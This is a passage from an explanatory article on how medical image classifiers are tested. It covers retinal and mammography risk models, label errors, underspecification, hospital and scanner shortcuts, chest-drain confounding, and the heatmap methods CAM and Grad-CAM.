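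The results with tissue slides are limited by how many slides were used and how they were chosen. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing a bird on 24 new slides measures its accuracy only to within 28 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 85% from guessing but not from 70%. A pathologist had also picked fairly clear examples from one medical centre. The birds most often misclassified unusual slides, such as benign tissue with densely packed cells, and a hospital's ordinary caseload would probably include more of these.

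### Sex from photographs of the retina

The pigeons learned a task that pathologists can already do, but some classifiers do things that no doctor can, and for these a test may be the only evidence available. Eye specialists cannot tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, but *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) reported a network that could, with an AUC of 0.97.

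*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the result with software that let doctors train a network without writing code. It used 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and kept each participant's photographs together when dividing the data. On later photographs from the same study, the AUC was 0.93 and the accuracy 86.5%. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy was 78.6%. Most of the drop came from patients with disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina, for whom accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 85.4% for the other patients. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) obtained an AUC of 0.80 with its own network on retinal photographs from another mixed group of eye patients.

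Researchers have since found some of the differences. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas reflect more green and blue light in photographs than men's, and that their optic discs, where the nerve leaves the eye, are more oval. A model built from such measurements reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. The gap between 0.78 and 0.97 is large, but it is only a rough measure of what remains unexplained because the populations differ. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes an earlier network, built to be readable, that found evidence for "male" mostly in the optic disc and for "female" mostly in the macula, the area around the fovea. Its developers could not name the features within these regions that provided the evidence.

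Predicting a patient's sex from a retinal photograph is useful only as a demonstration. The label is almost always correct and easy to check, so there is little doubt that the networks detect something real.

### Predicting breast cancer from a normal mammogram

The same ability could help doctors predict who will develop breast cancer. Mirai, a network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital, estimates a woman's risk for each of the next five years from the four standard views of a screening mammogram. Its developers trained it on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients, according to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*. One part of the network converts each view into a set of features, and another combines the four sets. The last layer starts from a base risk and adds a non-negative amount for each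 year, so the five-year risk is never lower than the four-year risk.

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai had a concordance index of 0.76 to 0.81 in its developers' tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. The concordance index generalises the AUC to cases where follow-up times differ. A larger validation in 2022 covered 62,185 patients at seven sites in five countries, and *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk* notes that Mirai performed about equally well for African American and white women.

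Other researchers have obtained lower figures. In a comparison by Arasu and colleagues, described in *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.67. The Tyrer-Cuzick model, which relies on a questionnaire about family history and other risk factors, did worse, at 0.61. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found a concordance index of 0.63 in Mexican women.

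In the largest recent test, *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran Mirai and three other risk models on 112,621 British mammograms that radiologists had read as clear. Over the next five years, 1,225 of them were followed by a cancer diagnosis. The AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.72, but were reported without saying which belonged to which model. One model did noticeably worse on mammograms from Philips machines than on those from GE machines. The 4% of women with the highest scores accounted for almost 20% of the future cancers with the best two models and about 10% with the weakest, compared with the 4% expected by chance. The scores help predict cancer, but even with the best model, about four-fifths of the cancers occurred in women outside this top group.

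Doctors have also begun to use Mirai on new patients. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at a San Francisco hospital that serves many people without private insurance. The hospital used Mirai's one-year score to decide which women to offer an immediate reading. Mirai flagged 12.7% of 4,145 women, and this group had 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found. Among flagged women who needed further imaging, the median wait to complete it was 1.3 hours for those who took up the offer, compared with about 36 days for those who came on ordinary days. These cancers were already detectable, so the study is stronger evidence for using Mirai to decide whose scans to read first than for its five-year predictions.

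Regulators have accepted the general approach. The FDA (2025) created a new class of device for image-based breast cancer risk software when it authorised Clairity's Allix5. Manufacturers in this class must test on representative data not used in development, justify how they decided who had cancer, report results for subgroups and types of machine, and monitor performance after sale. They must also describe the algorithm and its inputs and outputs, but the order does not require them to say which features of the breast produce a high score. In November 2026 the agency cleared DeepHealth's Mammo Risk, which Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography News* was the first such software for 3D mammograms.

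If regulators required every classifier to use features that doctors can recognise, Mirai would not qualify. Its developers trained it on whole images and, as *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* notes, it is not clear why it performs well. Women would have to rely on questionnaires, which predict breast cancer risk less accurately. Regina Barzilay, one of Mirai's developers, asks in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* why patients should lose the benefit of patterns that are too subtle for people to see.

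This is a good argument against limiting classifiers to what doctors already know, but a weaker one against asking developers to investigate what their classifiers use, since they might find a new sign of risk. The drawbacks of a stricter rule also depend on the alternatives. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* contrasts Mirai with Transpara, a commercial model that first extracts clinically meaningful features and then combines them. Transpara was one of the four models in the British test, but the results are anonymous, so it is unclear whether working this way made it less accurate.

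When a classifier relies on features nobody can see, a radiologist also cannot check its result by looking at the scan again, as they could with a suspicious mass. The only way to check whether a risk of 4% is right for a normal mammogram is to follow many women for years, which makes the quality of the test data especially important. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in the same Undark article that medical data sets are often pieced together from many sources and represent no real group of patients. A company already sells one of these risk tests directly to women for $249, but even an accurate risk score may not help anyone. *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes the physician Kenny Lin, who points out that nobody has shown that more accurate risk prediction leads to better outcomes for patients.

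### Errors in the test labels

A held-out test measures agreement with the labels. Suppose a classifier is wrong about the disease in a share e of cases, and a share η of the labels are wrong for unrelated reasons. The test will then show an error rate of

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η

If the classifier's true error rate e is 5% and the label error rate η is 10%, the measured error is 14%, so the classifier looks worse than it is. It can look better than it is when the test labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, as with emphysema in ChestX-ray14. A larger test set would not fix this, because it would only measure agreement with the wrong labels more precisely.

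The remedy is to check a random sample of labels against better evidence. If an expert checks 300 labels and finds no mistakes, up to about 1% of all the labels could still be wrong. A much smaller sample can expose a serious problem. Oakden-Rayner's sample of 50 emphysema films had a margin of error of 19 points, but it still showed that most of the labels were almost certainly wrong.

When a classifier disagrees with a label, the label is sometimes wrong. In Korot and colleagues' test set, one participant's recorded sex differed from the sex shown by genetic analysis. The network's answer matched the genetic result but counted as an error. One photograph proves little about the network, but it shows why developers should examine apparent mistakes before training the network to avoid them.

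Labels about the future are harder to establish because some patients disappear from the records. A woman with no recorded cancer may be healthy, or she may have moved away and been diagnosed elsewhere. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* therefore excludes every mammogram without 12 months of follow-up. The remaining labels are more reliable, but women who keep attending the same hospital may differ from those who do not, so the test may no longer represent everyone screened. Clairity kept the uncertain cases. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Allix5*, it counted a biopsy-proven cancer within five years as positive and a clear examination at five years or later as negative. It gave the remaining women an estimated probability of cancer, so the result depends on the statistical model behind those estimates.

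A correct label can also differ from what the doctor needs to know. In the Allix5 study, "cancer within five years" included cancers that radiologists found on the same mammogram. The summary gives results with and without these cancers. The last two columns below compare predicted and actual five-year risk for the highest-scoring tenth of examinations.

| Examinations included | Number | AUC | Predicted risk, top tenth | Observed risk, top tenth |
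|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77,511 | 0.70 | 9.05% | 9.19% |
| Without cancers found at that screening | 77,072 | 0.66 | 8.65% | 5.73% |

Removing 439 examinations, fewer than 1 in 150, made an accurate prediction 50% too high. Doctors are supposed to consult the score after the radiologist has read the mammogram, so a woman whose mammogram looked clear belongs in the second row. The labelling warns that scores above 5% may overstate the risk. The FDA thought the harm would be limited, because guidelines recommend extra screening or other measures at risks well below 5%. The AUC of 0.66 was still above the study's target of 0.64, which the developers based on the performance of older risk models.

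### Different classifiers with the same score

Even with perfect labels, a test may not distinguish between classifiers that will behave differently in use. Suppose a network scores an eye photograph by adding up two features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training and held-out photograph. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give the same scores on all of these photographs. If a new camera reduces x₂ to zero, a network that uses only x₁ will work as before, while one that uses only x₂ will give every patient a score of zero. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it produces may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights.

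When a misleading feature improves the score on the training data, training for the best score should produce a classifier that relies on that feature every time. In underspecification, by contrast, a better classifier with an equally good score exists, but developers cannot tell from the test that it is better.

To see whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease. All ten shared a design and were trained on the same photographs, from the United States and India. They differed only in the random starting values used in the last stage of training. The team tested them on 3,712 photographs from camera types used in training and 287 from a type that was not. The AUCs varied more between networks on the new camera type than on the standard test, and the smaller sample would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the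 networks gave almost equally well-calibrated probabilities for each of the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed markedly on the fifth.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten networks that classify skin conditions, and compared their accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied between the networks more than chance would readily explain for type IV (p = 0.03), but not for types II, III or V. With four comparisons, the probability that at least one would reach that level by chance is roughly 11%, and they describe the finding as exploratory. The eye experiment is better evidence, but it concerns a single new camera and shows only that the networks diverged, not that any of them became unsafe.

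Neither experiment contradicts Hoeffding's inequality. Each eye network's score was a fair estimate of its performance on the familiar cameras. But a hospital cannot assume that a retrained version with the same score will behave like the old one, even if the developers changed only the random numbers. Rothwell and colleagues found something similar when they compared four risk models with different designs. The two best models captured 241 and 236 future cancers in the top 4% of scores, but many of the cancers captured by the four models were captured by only one of them. Whether a woman was offered an extra scan could therefore depend on which product her clinic had bought.

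D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour that the average score does not cover. Developers can measure accuracy separately for each group of patients, test on images from new equipment, or alter a scan in a way that should not affect the answer and see whether the score changes. Some of these tests can distinguish between classifiers with the same average score without explaining how they work, and choosing the one that passes need not reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. However, developers have to know which changes to test. The eye experiment was possible because the records showed which type of camera had taken each photograph, but hospitals do not record every difference that might affect a classifier. When John Zech and colleagues examined pneumonia classifiers, for example, the relevant difference was the hospital itself.

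## Checking whether it relies on the hospital or scanner instead of the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a pneumonia classifier trained in one hospital would work in another. They copied CheXNet's design and collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's patient care network. The NIH X-rays were the ChestX-ray14 collection that CheXNet's developers had used.

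Films labelled "pneumonia" made up 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff take to the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana films showed outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai films also applied the label more readily, because it counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility.

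Zech and colleagues trained one network on the NIH films, one on the Mount Sinai films and one on both. The table gives each network's AUC on films from patients who were not in its training set.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai films | NIH films | Both together | Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

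The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled held-out films, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. It also did much worse on each hospital's films separately than on the two sets together. Pooling the films does not make disease easier to see in any of them, so the network could probably tell which hospital a film came from.

To check whether this was possible, the researchers trained another network to identify the hospital. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films, over 99.9% for each. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, since these tokens vary between hospitals. Removing them would not have solved the problem, because the network divided each image into 49 regions, and on an average NIH film about 36 of those regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at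 least 95% certainty.

### How well a rule that ignores the lungs can score

Zech and colleagues also calculated the AUC of a rule that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai film a higher score than every NIH film. This AUC can be checked from the published figures. In the test set, about 2,869 of the 8,388 Mount Sinai films (34.2%) and about 265 of the 22,062 NIH films (1.2%) were positive for pneumonia. Mount Sinai therefore supplied a share a = 0.9155 of the films with pneumonia and a share b = 0.2020 of the films without it.

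To find the rule's AUC, take one random film with pneumonia and one without. The rule ranks the pair correctly if the film with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. If both are from the same hospital, they get equal scores, which count as half. This gives

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b) / 2

which is (1 + 0.9155 − 0.2020) / 2, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861. The small difference probably arises because prevalence in the test films was not exactly the same as in the whole collection.

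In about three-quarters of all pairs, the two films come from different hospitals. Given its AUCs within each hospital, the network must have ranked about 98% of these mixed pairs correctly to reach its pooled score of 0.931. The rule that ignores the lungs also ranks about 98% of them correctly.

The difference would matter in use. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of the films labelled as pneumonia, the network cleared 71% of the healthy films in the pooled held-out test but only 23% of those in Indiana. The Indiana collection had only 39 films with pneumonia, so the AUC there could plausibly be from 0.745 to 0.885, but even the top of that range is well below the 0.931 from the pooled test. Training on both hospitals did not obviously harm the network, whose AUC in Indiana was higher than that of either single-hospital network, although the margins of error overlap. But the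 shortcut inflated the network's results on the pooled test, which made it look far better than it was.

### Changing only the prevalence

Hospitals differ in many ways besides disease prevalence. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues trained a network on each of five groups of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital. They kept the overall prevalence at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

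| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC, held-out films | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When prevalence was equal across the hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out films. As the difference in prevalence grew, in either direction, the held-out AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. The Indiana figures are imprecise, but a developer who chose the network with the best held-out score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

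This happens because identifying the hospital can lower cross-entropy, the loss that training is meant to reduce. In the most unequal group, a network using only the overall prevalence would do best by giving every film a score of 0.05, for an average loss of about 0.199. A network that could identify the hospital would give 0.099 to every Mount Sinai film and 0.001 to every NIH film, reducing the loss to about 0.165 without learning anything about pneumonia. In the balanced group, identifying the hospital does not lower the loss, so there is no reason for training to strengthen that pattern.

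### Testing at other hospitals

Testing the classifier on labelled scans from other hospitals can expose this kind of shortcut, because a cue specific to the training hospitals does not help elsewhere. The test does not require an explanation of how the classifier works.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx, a public collection of about 30,000 chest X-rays, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit. The COVIDx network had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on its own held-out films, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections, which is only slightly better than chance. The Henry Ford network had an AUC of 0.78 on its own films and 0.75 to 0.79 on the outside ones. Choosing between the networks by held-out score would therefore have favoured the one that performed worse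 on outside films.

Henry Ford's films of infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals over the same months, so a classifier could not use the hospital to tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the groups in COVIDx differed in contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings. They took 46,894 normal X-rays from another source, divided them at random, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Since none of these films showed disease, the networks could only learn the alteration. On COVIDx, the networks trained on contrast separated infected from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.81, and those trained on sharpness did so with an AUC of 0.84. On the three outside collections, the networks' AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing.

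Developers can use this method to check their data before they train a classifier, but it finds only the cues they think to test. DeGrave and colleagues had already shown that COVID-19 classifiers could use other cues, such as markers on the film.

External tests can also miss a problem if they include too few sick patients. Zech and colleagues' two networks that were each trained at a single hospital had slightly lower AUCs in Indiana than on held-out films from their own hospitals, but the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to tell whether the drop was real. Less accurate labels at the new hospital can also cause a drop, even if the classifier doesn't rely on the hospital or scanner.

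In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the researcher Haoran Zhang advises hospitals with enough data to train models on their own, which avoids the problem of moving a model between hospitals. Differences within a hospital remain, however. Zech and colleagues found that a network could always tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

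### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

Some shortcuts, such as chest drains, exist in every hospital. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, while the collapse may be subtle.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested a copy of CheXNet on the NIH chest X-rays. Oakden-Rayner looked through the network's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. She then recorded which X-rays showed a drain. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC hid this difference because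 80% of the cases had a drain.

The network performed best on patients with drains, who are already being treated and are usually out of danger. It might miss untreated cases in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains. Those are the cases doctors most want to find, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

The gap does not prove that the network was using the drains, since treated cases might be easier to recognise for some other reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its own classifiers gave higher scores to films with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax, in both men and women and in two collections.

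An external test could easily miss this shortcut. If d is the share of pneumothorax cases with a drain, then

overall sensitivity = d × (sensitivity with a drain) + (1 − d) × (sensitivity without a drain)

If a classifier catches 95% of pneumothorax cases with a drain and 50% of those without, and 80% of cases have drains, its overall sensitivity is 86%. It will have the same sensitivity at any other hospital where 80% of cases have drains. Since doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax in much the same way, ten external tests could all give reassuring results. But among new arrivals in the emergency department, almost no cases have drains, and the classifier would miss about half of them.

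The remedy is to report results separately for subgroups, but someone first has to identify the subgroups that matter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared several ways to identify them. In one, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. For a hip fracture classifier, this method showed that sensitivity was 98.1% overall but only 90.0% for subtle fractures, though the second figure is a rough estimate based on just 38 films. The method also misses any subgroup that the experts didn't think of.

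Looking through a classifier's mistakes, as Oakden-Rayner did with the drains, can reveal unexpected subgroups, but a rare subgroup may not produce enough mistakes for anyone to notice. Software can help by clustering films that the network represents in similar ways. Among pneumothorax cases, 84% of the films in a cluster with few errors showed a drain, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. The same method was of little use on a collection of bone X-rays.

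Hospitals often want to define subgroups from their existing records, which is cheaper but less reliable. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, found that a field in the image files gave the direction of the X-ray in only 56.5% of cases. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting results by recorded categories cannot detect failures caused by unrecorded features of the image signal. Software that looks for unusual scans can also miss small changes in how staff took the image, even when those changes reduce the classifier's accuracy.

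### Balancing the test set and covering parts of the image

If researchers suspect that a classifier relies on a particular cue, they can test it on scans where that cue doesn't help predict the label. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues did this with hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, networks could identify the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. Most such variables were associated with fractures. A model that used only data on how the hospital handled the patient, without the X-ray, predicted fractures better than the image network, with an AUC of 0.89.

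Badgeley and colleagues then paired each film showing a fracture with one that didn't. They first chose the films without fractures at random, then matched them to the fracture films on more and more variables.

| What the two groups had in common | AUC of the image network |
|---|---|
| Nothing, chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
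| All of these, plus scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

Once the groups matched on every recorded variable, the network did no better than guessing. Matching them only on age and sex would have revealed almost nothing.

The network was weak. To save time, the researchers had shrunk the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and retrained only the final step of a network built for ordinary photographs, using just 572 X-rays of fractures. When they applied the same kind of test to a stronger classifier from Adelaide, the one with 98.1% sensitivity, its AUC stayed at 0.99. Its developers had more fractures to train on, cropped each image to the hip joint first, and kept it at a higher resolution. The researchers had fewer variables for matching in Adelaide, but the result shows that some black-box classifiers pass a test designed to remove their shortcuts.

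Balancing also makes comparisons between patient groups fairer. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a classifier may seem worse for one group only because that group has different diseases. The paper therefore gives every group the same mix of findings and labels before comparing results.

Another check is to cover part of the image. A network that still detects lung disease with the lungs covered must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays from tests of this kind. For glaucoma in eye photographs, accuracy on partly covered images gave no sign of a shortcut, but a misleading feature in the same place as the disease would be hard to find this way.

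Researchers can also erase a specific cue and see whether accuracy falls. Selby and colleagues built a tool that removes writing and markers from chest X-rays. It removed them completely from 88.5% of test X-rays, and most of the others had none to remove. The team then trained networks to recognise whether an X-ray showed the chest from the front or the back. A network trained on the original X-rays became significantly less accurate when the writing was removed, so it had apparently been using the writing as a clue. Networks trained without the writing did well whether or not it was present.

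### Cues that people cannot see

All these checks require someone to suspect a particular cue, and radiologists cannot see some cues. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the networks' AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.98. Radiologists generally believe they cannot identify race from an X-ray.

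The researchers tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' disease labels reached at most 0.61. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, made little difference to the networks' performance. In most cases, the networks did nearly as well with one-ninth of the X-ray as with the whole. They could still predict race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

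Later work suggests that networks predict race partly from how staff take the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings affect the predictions, and that correcting for them reduced classifiers' tendency to miss more disease in underserved groups. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks using heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but not race. Their predictions of race seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups. These findings do not fully explain the X-ray results, because Gichoya and colleagues' networks still predicted race when all the images came from a single hospital or one type of equipment.

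A model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease, and Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether disease classifiers do. A later MIT study, summarised by Everyday AI, found that the models best at predicting demographic characteristics also had the largest differences in accuracy between groups. This would be expected if the models used race, sex or age as a shortcut, but the association does not prove that they did. Hospitals that record patients' race can still measure accuracy separately for each racial group without knowing whether the model uses race as a shortcut.

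Cues that nobody would think to record are harder to plan for. In 2024 Hill, Schilling and colleagues showed that a network could appear to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. Knees contain no plausible sign of this, and Dartmouth Health explains that the network relied on incidental differences such as X-ray equipment and clinic markers. Attempts to remove these cues had little success because the networks found other patterns. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

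A useful precaution, then, is to test whether a network can predict something absurd from a set of scans. If it can, the scans contain patterns that could also mislead it about a disease. But if it cannot predict beer drinking, the data set is not necessarily safe, because another label might have a different shortcut.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of images but not for any one diagnosis, and adapt it to a particular task. Some are vision-language models, which learn from images together with written reports. This broader training might make them less dependent on the quirks of one hospital.

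The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several vision-language models on pneumothorax. All but one did better on X-rays with chest drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score combining the share of cases found with the share of positive results that are correct. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) added a simple classifier to one of these models, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without.

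The small gap does not rule out a shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues compared patients who had a pneumothorax and a drain with patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. Because both groups had drains, a network that relied on drains might gain nothing in this comparison. The drain labels for healthy patients also came from another program. When the researchers looked at five images, three labelled as having no drain did show one.

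The evidence is stronger in pathology, where specialists examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories stain the tissue to make its structure visible, and the colours vary. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows samples of the same tissue type that are noticeably more purple at one hospital than at another.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how much this affects ten foundation models. Each model converts an image into a list of numbers, and images with similar lists are neighbours. For every image, the researchers took its 50 nearest neighbours and calculated

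R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

with both counts added up over all images. A value below 1 means that the hospital influences the arrangement more than the cancer does. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Another, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's numbers could identify the hospital 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

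A classifier can give a wrong diagnosis because it is in effect matching slides by laboratory. De Jong and colleagues looked at cases in which a classifier based on Phikon-v2 gave the wrong cancer type because the nearest images were of another cancer. More than 95% of the closest misleading images came from the same hospital as the patient's image. If the hospital had made no difference, the figure would have been about 20%, since the comparison included five hospitals.

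Larger models and more data have helped but have not solved the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study by Kömen and colleagues in which 20 pathology models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a later version of the index, which has a maximum of 1. Models trained on more data tended to do better, but even correcting the colours and adjusting the models' outputs for each hospital did not remove the loss of accuracy between hospitals.

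The benchmark that many developers now use covers 34 medical centres and, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains, reflects differences in staining, scanners, surgery and laboratory procedures. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reported that further training against such differences raised every tested model's score, by between 0.048 and 0.366. The scores levelled off at about 0.9, and the models lost little of their ability to distinguish types of tissue. That is a large improvement on the models of early 2025, although the training targets differences that researchers already know about.

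### When a stable cue may be acceptable

Badgeley and colleagues argue that a classifier that works without a doctor can benefit from using information about the patient and the hospital, whether or not anyone knows it does so. If, in every hospital, patients with priority orders are more likely to have fractures, a program that recognises those orders will make better predictions on average.

Relying on a stable cue other than the disease is reasonable for some purposes. A researcher searching an archive for old cases of pneumothorax may not care whether the program detects the collapsed lung or the drain used to treat it. The same program would be dangerous in an emergency department, where it could miss patients who don't have a drain yet. A stable cue is therefore acceptable only if the patients the classifier is meant to help also have it.

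Even a cue that is present at the right time may add little to what the doctor already knows. In the blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech gives the example of portable X-rays. Doctors everywhere order them for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. A classifier could therefore use the type of X-ray to help predict pneumonia in any hospital. But the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knew that the patient was very ill, and wanted to know what was in the lungs.

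Such a classifier can also lead a doctor to count the same evidence twice. Suppose 3% of patients have a hip fracture and a priority order triples the odds, raising the probability to about 8.5%. If the classifier flags the X-ray only because it detected signs of a priority order, the flag adds no new information. A doctor who treats it as independent evidence and triples the odds again will estimate the probability at about 22%.

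Badgeley and colleagues simulated this mistake with a formula that combined the image network's score with other information as if the two were independent. With patient information, the formula's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for the overlap. With hospital information added, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. The formula ranked patients only slightly worse, and combining the evidence was still better than ignoring the image. But AUC measures only whether patients are in the right order, so it would not show that a doctor had overestimated everyone's risk.

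Autonomous software avoids double counting because no doctor adds further evidence, but if it relies on signs that doctors already suspected a fracture, it will tend to miss fractures in patients nobody suspected of having one. If it also relies on the scanner, staff who know this can retest it before the hospital replaces its machines, instead of perhaps finding out only after it has missed some fractures.

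## Using heatmaps and altered images to find out what it relies on

Finding out what a classifier relies on is a job for an auditor, who may be a developer, a regulator or a hospital specialist. An auditor can spend weeks on one classifier, comparing thousands of explanations and checking them by experiment. Even an explanation too unreliable for a decision about one patient can therefore suggest what to test.

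### Computing a heatmap

CheXNet's developers made their heatmaps by class activation mapping. The network's last layers produce a stack of feature maps, each a grid of seven by seven numbers. The network averages each map over its 49 positions, multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. If Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k at position (i, j), wₖ is the map's weight and b is a constant, the total is

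S = b + Σₖ wₖ × (average of Aₖ over all positions)

from which the network calculates its score. The heatmap uses the same weights but skips the averaging:

M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

Suppose there are only two maps, with weights 2 and −1. At a position over the lung where their values are 3 and 1, M is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. At a corner where their values are 0 and 4, M is 2 × 0 − 1 × 4 = −4. Averaging M over all 49 positions and adding b gives exactly S, so the heatmap accounts for all of S except b. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the film and colours it.

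The result is coarse. Each of the 49 squares covers 32 by 32 pixels of the shrunken film, and its value also depends on pixels outside the square, because every layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before.

Class activation mapping works only for networks that average their last maps and weight the averages directly. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, extends it to other designs by taking the weights from gradients:

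αₖ = average over all positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The gradient is the rate at which S rises as that value in the map increases. Grad-CAM sums αₖAₖ(i, j) over all k at each position and usually sets negative totals to zero. In a network like CheXNet, the gradient is wₖ/49 at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the same pattern as M wherever M is positive. In other networks, Grad-CAM is an approximation.

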